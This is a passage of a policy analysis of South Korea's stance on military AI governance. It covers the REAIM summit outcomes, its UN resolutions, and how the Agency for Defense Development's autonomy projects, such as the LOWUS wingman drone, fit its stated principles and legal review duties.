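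The new document, *Pathways to Action*, is more specific than the Blueprint. It invites states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, whereas the Blueprint only encouraged the development of review procedures. It also recommends audit trails, incident reporting and a national official responsible for coordination, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Another recommendation is that states share their legal review methods where national security allows, which partly provides for the disclosure that the Blueprint lacked. Many of these recommendations include qualifiers such as "consider" or "where feasible".

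*Pathways to Action* lists factors that determine what human involvement is appropriate, including the operational context, the function of the system, and the training and fatigue of its users. This resembles South Korea's case-by-case approach in Geneva, although here it is a matter of policy, not law. The document is firmer about decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace" human judgement.

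It also leaves out three of the five main recommendations of the Global Commission that the Hague summit set up: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS found the omission of the nuclear agreement unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals.

The drop in support has at least two possible causes that are hard to separate: the text was more demanding, and international relations had deteriorated. Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their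 adversaries do not. The detail of the text was probably not decisive for the United States, which had opposed a much less demanding UN resolution three months earlier.

### Three resolutions at the United Nations

South Korea and the Netherlands started work on a UN resolution early in 2024, months before the Seoul summit. The First Committee adopted it on 6 November. *ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as the first UN resolution specifically on military AI and the third that South Korea had led in the committee since joining the UN in 1991. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), adopted on 24 December, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of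 governments and others in a report. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, gives the vote as 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions.

South Korea's 2025 contribution to that report repeated the Blueprint's six principles almost word for word. It covered only military AI other than LAWS. South Korea argued that it would be "premature" to establish legally binding instruments for such AI without a shared understanding of what responsible military AI is, and that overly restrictive discussions could stifle innovation. Its position on autonomous weapons was less clear, because it left open whether the rules should be binding.

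The argument has some force, because military AI ranges from logistics software to nuclear early warning, and a single treaty could hardly set useful rules for all of it. But it is weaker for narrow subjects. More than 60 states had already agreed in Seoul that humans must keep control over nuclear decisions, and they could turn that agreement into law without first defining responsible AI in general, though the nuclear powers might not accept such a law.

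The 2025 resolution added a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva. Kim (2025) introduced it with more than 60 co-sponsors and, in *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*, called the exchange part of a "step-by-step process". The First Committee approved the resolution on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology.

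South Korea's main ally, the United States, and its main adversary, North Korea, both voted against a South Korean resolution that required states only to hold talks. This is a problem for the argument for voluntary rules, which assumes that states will stay in a process that requires little of them. However, the American reversal followed a change of president, and more states voted in favour than in the previous year's Assembly vote.

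The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. The participants did not agree on what to do, but most wanted further consultations. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider next steps for the General Assembly.

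South Korea and the Netherlands then put forward a third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The First Committee adopted it on 30 October 2026 with 171 states in favour, according to an article on the South Korean government's website, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). It is unclear whether the full Assembly has voted on it.

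The 171 votes are almost four times the number of states that endorsed *Pathways to Action*. The gap partly reflects the smaller attendance in A Coruña, but states were also agreeing to different things. A vote for the resolution supports more talks, while endorsing *Pathways to Action* means accepting recommendations on how a country's own armed forces should test, document and review their systems. Those talks may nevertheless become the main forum for the subject. When the Spanish summit ended, no country had announced that it would host a fourth summit.

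## The Agency for Defense Development's autonomy research compared with the stated positions

Many South Korean military AI systems begin as research at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), so any commitment to test, document and review such systems would have to apply there first. Most public information about ADD's work comes from unveilings, trade fairs and procurement announcements, which usually cover what a machine can do but rarely who decides when it fires.

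### The Defense AI Center

In April 2024 the Defense Ministry opened the Defense AI Center at ADD in Daejeon. It has about 110 civilian and military staff, according to the Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*. They work on battlefield awareness, on adapting civilian AI for military use, and on manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed vehicles or aircraft operate with robotic ones. It is unclear whether the centre is a department of ADD or a ministry body on ADD's premises. Its relationship to the defence AI institute that Kwak Ki-ho heads there is also unclear.

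*Analysis of the current status of development of core technologies* (Kim, 2023) reports that the ministry had announced the centre in July 2022 together with a three-stage plan for defence AI. In the first stage, AI recognises objects in sensor data. In the second, it assesses the situation, and in the third, it proposes a course of action to a commander and helps implement it. The commander still makes the decision in the third stage, but the plan does not specify how much of the implementation a machine would do by itself.

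Kim also counted the projects in the national defence technology plan for 2022 to 2036. Of 837 core projects, 108 were in AI, costing about 1.09 trillion won, and 84 were in manned-unmanned systems, costing about 982 billion won. Half of the manned-unmanned projects concerned autonomous missions. These are national totals, and ADD's share is not public.

Organisations other than ADD run much of the autonomy work that made the news in 2026. On 12 October the Defense Ministry opened the first of five planned AI hubs, in Pangyo, to train robots for jobs such as mine clearance. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) calls it the country's first defence AI centre, although ADD's is more than two years older. The ministry also plans a separate hub in Daejeon, where ADD is based. The army ran the October exercise in Yangpyeong that The Korea Herald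 covered. Arms companies have their own programmes too. *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons* (Kim, 2026) reports, for example, that Hanwha Aerospace wants a howitzer planned for the mid-2030s to operate eventually without a crew.

### Projects in the air, on the ground and at sea

The best-documented ADD project is the Low Observable Wingman UAV System (LOWUS), a stealthy uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. ADD and Korean Air started it in 2021, showed the first demonstrator in Busan on 25 February 2025 and plan to finish in 2027. *South Korea unveils 'loyal wingman' tech demonstrator* (Kadidal, 2025) reports that ADD said the aircraft would be "autonomously capable" of reconnaissance, electronic warfare and attack. DAPA supports the work through a programme for future defence technology, but neither that article nor *South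 Korea introduces LOWUS UAV technology demonstrator* (Mukherjee, 2025) gives a budget.

ADD expected a first flight in 2025. That October, Janes (2025) reported that Korean Air had built two prototypes and was preparing them for flight tests. A company manager then told FlightGlobal that the first aircraft was undergoing ground tests at ADD and would fly in 2026. No report of a first flight has turned up. The prototypes use Ukrainian engines, and in July 2026 DAPA and ADD showed a prototype of a Korean engine for this type of aircraft (Kadidal, *South Korea unveils new UAV engines*).

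Descriptions of the pilot's role differ. Mukherjee writes that LOWUS will carry out strikes "under pilot command", while Army Recognition's *First South Korean Stealth Drone LOWUS Enhances Survivability of KF-21 Fighters* (2025) describes it as acting "under the supervision of a crewed aircraft". A pilot in command might order each attack, whereas a supervising pilot might only watch and intervene when something goes wrong, but neither phrase establishes who authorises the aircraft to fire.

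ADD led the development of a six-wheeled reconnaissance vehicle with Hanwha Defense. Asia Economy's *The Battlefield Where Soldiers Disappeared... They Step Forward* lists its functions as remote and autonomous driving, day and night surveillance, telling friend from foe, detecting mines and chemical agents, and "remote armament". The exploratory phase ran from October 2018 to April 2021. The prototype passed a test of its performance and suitability for military use, Aju Daily reported at the time, and DAPA aimed to deploy the vehicle in 2027. There seems to be no public figure for how often it mistook friend for foe.

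Full development was due to end in September 2026, but it is unclear whether ADD met that date. The budget is also uncertain, because the won and dollar figures Aju Daily gives for this phase differ by a factor of about four. Janes calls the vehicle "strike-capable". The words "remote armament" suggest that a soldier fires the weapon from a distance, perhaps from the separate control vehicle DAPA planned to use with it.

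ADD also works on systems that only sense. Since 2022 it has developed a radar that uses laser light and AI to detect and identify small drones, and Airforce Technology reports a demonstration at a test site in Sejong. Much less is known about its work at sea. Yang's *What About the Korean-Style Stealth Unmanned Combat Aircraft?* reports that ADD was starting to develop medium-to-large uncrewed submarines in August 2020, but what they would do without a human is not public.

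| Function | LOWUS aircraft | Ground vehicle | Drone-detecting radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Autonomous, with direct pilot control in tests | Remote or autonomous | None |
| Detection | Autonomous reconnaissance | Surveillance and friend-or-foe identification | AI detection and identification |
| Target selection | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Engagement | "Autonomously capable" of attack | Remote armament | None |
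| Who authorises fire | Not disclosed | Probably a remote operator | Not applicable |

### LOWUS and the South Korean definition

Whether LOWUS meets South Korea's working definition of LAWS depends on who would select its targets. It would meet the definition if a pilot assigned an area and LOWUS looked for targets there and attacked them, but not if the pilot designated every target and LOWUS only worked out how to reach and strike it. ADD's phrase "autonomously capable" could describe either arrangement.

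Whether the aircraft is an autonomous weapon may depend largely on what it does when it loses contact with the pilot, since an enemy would probably try to jam the connection. It could return to base, complete an attack the pilot had already approved, or keep searching for targets and attacking them. The ability to do the last of these would clearly make it an autonomous weapon, even if the air force never used that function. ADD does not appear to have said which of these it intends.

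In the tests planned for 2027, the pilot of a crewed aircraft is to control LOWUS directly. This is a sensible way to begin, but it may not show how an operational version would work.

### LOWUS and the prohibition

The prohibition that South Korea supports would almost certainly not cover LOWUS, even if it turned out to be fully autonomous. It applies to weapons that are unlawful by nature, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. An aircraft that can aim a guided weapon at a radar station is not indiscriminate by nature, whether a pilot or software chose the station. The prohibition would apply only if the targeting were so poor that no commander could direct the aircraft at a military objective anywhere.

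The draft articles that South Korea sponsors are harder to satisfy, because they require adequate reliability and effects that people can anticipate and control. Judging LOWUS by them would require knowing how often it misidentifies targets in realistic conditions, including bad weather, decoys and jamming. No flights have been reported, so even ADD may not have that evidence yet.

### LOWUS and the Blueprint's principles

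Direct control by a pilot would easily meet the Blueprint's call for appropriate human involvement. In operational use, however, a pilot flying a fighter while watching several drones may have only seconds to check a proposed target. The number of drones per pilot and the time available for each decision would therefore be better indicators of human involvement than the phrase "under pilot command".

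The Blueprint calls for safeguards against malfunctions and bias. In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, South Korea supported further work on "rigorous testing and evaluation" protocols and continuous monitoring, and warned that flaws in data, algorithms or design could make a system behave in unintended ways. The only public evidence on LOWUS's reliability is that ground tests have taken place.

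An aircraft could satisfy the traceability principle by recording its sensor data and each step towards an attack, so that investigators could reconstruct a mistake. It is not known whether LOWUS does this. The national research plan gives some reason for doubt, since Kim classed only one of the 108 AI projects as work on explainable battlefield AI. That project had a budget of about 12 billion won, roughly one percent of the AI total. Other projects may include some work on explanation, and the plan may have changed since 2023.

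Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew how LOWUS reacts to jamming could exploit that reaction. But ADD could, with little military risk, disclose whether a person must approve every target and whether lawyers have reviewed the design.

### Domestic rules that could bind the laboratory

South Korea's diplomatic commitments would change ADD's work only if laws, ministry instructions or contracts required ADD to follow them. The clearest existing duty is the legal review required by Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which also covers research.

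AI makes this duty harder to apply. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, note that the treaty defines neither "new" nor "weapons", while developers keep changing AI systems after the first version. LOWUS could face this difficulty, since FlightGlobal describes the first aircraft as a "Block 1" configuration, which implies later ones. New targeting software could change what the aircraft can lawfully do without altering its airframe, so a review of the first version would not be enough.

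South Korea's 2025 submission lists testing, oversight and training among the measures it supports, but not legal review of weapons. The published accounts of LOWUS do not mention a review either. The ministry may have conducted one privately, as Article 36 allows.

Ethics or reliability guidelines would be a more detailed option. In June 2025 Japan's defence ministry issued a guideline on responsible AI for the research and development of defence equipment. Goussac and Boulanin compare it with national principles from France, the United States and the United Kingdom. Their comparison, which may be incomplete, includes no South Korean national document. A guideline like Japan's would suit ADD well because it addresses engineers while they can still change a design cheaply.

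The Defense Ministry set up a Defense Data and AI Committee in 2024, and a Defense AI Policy team followed in 2025. In a submission to the United Nations, South Korea described the committee as its "highest-level deliberative and decision-making body" in this field and presented both bodies as steps towards responsible use. The submission does not explain whether the committee examines individual weapons, or whether it could delay or stop an ADD project.

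South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. The exemption would presumably cover a system like LOWUS. The Defense AI Act that the ministry wanted by the end of 2026 could regulate such systems, but a law written mainly to speed up adoption might contain few safety requirements.

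### The pressure to move quickly

Goussac and Boulanin examined how Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom are trying to buy military AI faster. Through its Replicator programme, the United States set out in 2023 to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. American policy requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and approval by senior officials, and Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how the programme could meet both requirements in that time. Britain now limits digital programmes to three years, but its new procurement model does not explicitly provide for its commitments on responsible AI.

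South Korea is not among the cases, though it faces similar pressure. Kim complained in 2023 that developing and acquiring a system took about five years or more, and that security checks alone could take over three months. He wanted simpler procedures, but also more work on security and reliability. The falling number of conscripts adds to the pressure.

Goussac and Boulanin argue that governments can buy systems faster and still buy them responsibly if they question whether they need each system, test suppliers' claims independently and make clear who is responsible for each decision. A state laboratory gives South Korea an advantage in testing, because the government does not have to rely on a company's engineers. However, ADD is also one of the developers of LOWUS, so while it can test Korean Air's work, someone outside the project would have to check its own.

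### The sentry gun and the KAIST boycott

The SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea, caused an earlier controversy over autonomous weapons. Samsung Techwin developed it with Korea University and presented it in 2006. The gun could detect and track people by itself, but accounts disagreed about whether it could also fire by itself. The company later said that a human operator had to decide whether to fire. If the gun had an automatic firing mode, it would probably count as an autonomous weapon under South Korea's present definition.

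In February 2018 KAIST, a leading science university in Daejeon, opened a research centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. That April more than fifty AI researchers from some thirty countries threatened to boycott the university until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, replied almost at once that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons and would not research weapons that lacked such control. The researchers called off the boycott within days.

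ADD does not appear to have made a pledge comparable to KAIST's. It has less reason to, since a weapons laboratory depends much less on foreign colleagues than a university does. KAIST's pledge went further than the government's position, which does not treat human involvement in each use as a legal requirement. KAIST is due to support the ministry's planned AI hub in Daejeon, so the pledge may still affect military research outside ADD.

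### Two ways to read the record

On a sympathetic reading, the research and the diplomacy are consistent. South Korea never promised to avoid autonomous weapons, so developing one would not break a commitment. It asks that such weapons be lawful and reliable, and a government cannot find out whether they are without building and testing prototypes. The ADD projects known in some detail keep people involved, with a pilot for LOWUS and probably a remote operator for the ground vehicle. South Korea also endorsed the more demanding *Pathways to Action* in 2026, when the United States and China did not, which suggests that it cares about more than its freedom to develop weapons.

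The government's position arguably constrains ADD very little, and may be close to what the agency would have written itself. The prohibition covers weapons that are already illegal, the draft articles create no obligations, and the Blueprint explicitly presents responsible use as compatible with research. In 2025 South Korea warned that overly restrictive discussions could stifle innovation. An ADD official was among the opening speakers at the first Geneva meeting in 2014. ADD's research on stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft began earlier, with a first phase that Yang dates to 2010.

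The chronology does not prove that the research shaped the diplomacy. Governments normally consult their weapons experts before negotiating, and even those that want strict rules need technical advice. Better evidence would be a case where an international commitment led ADD to change, delay or abandon a project, or where the government rejected a rule because of ADD's plans. No public example of either is known.

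A rule on lost connections would be a good test of South Korea's stated positions. If states agreed that an uncrewed aircraft must stop attacking when its operator can no longer reach it, ADD might have to give up a useful function in LOWUS. South Korea could accept that loss, or it could argue that the law does not require the operator to be able to reach the aircraft.
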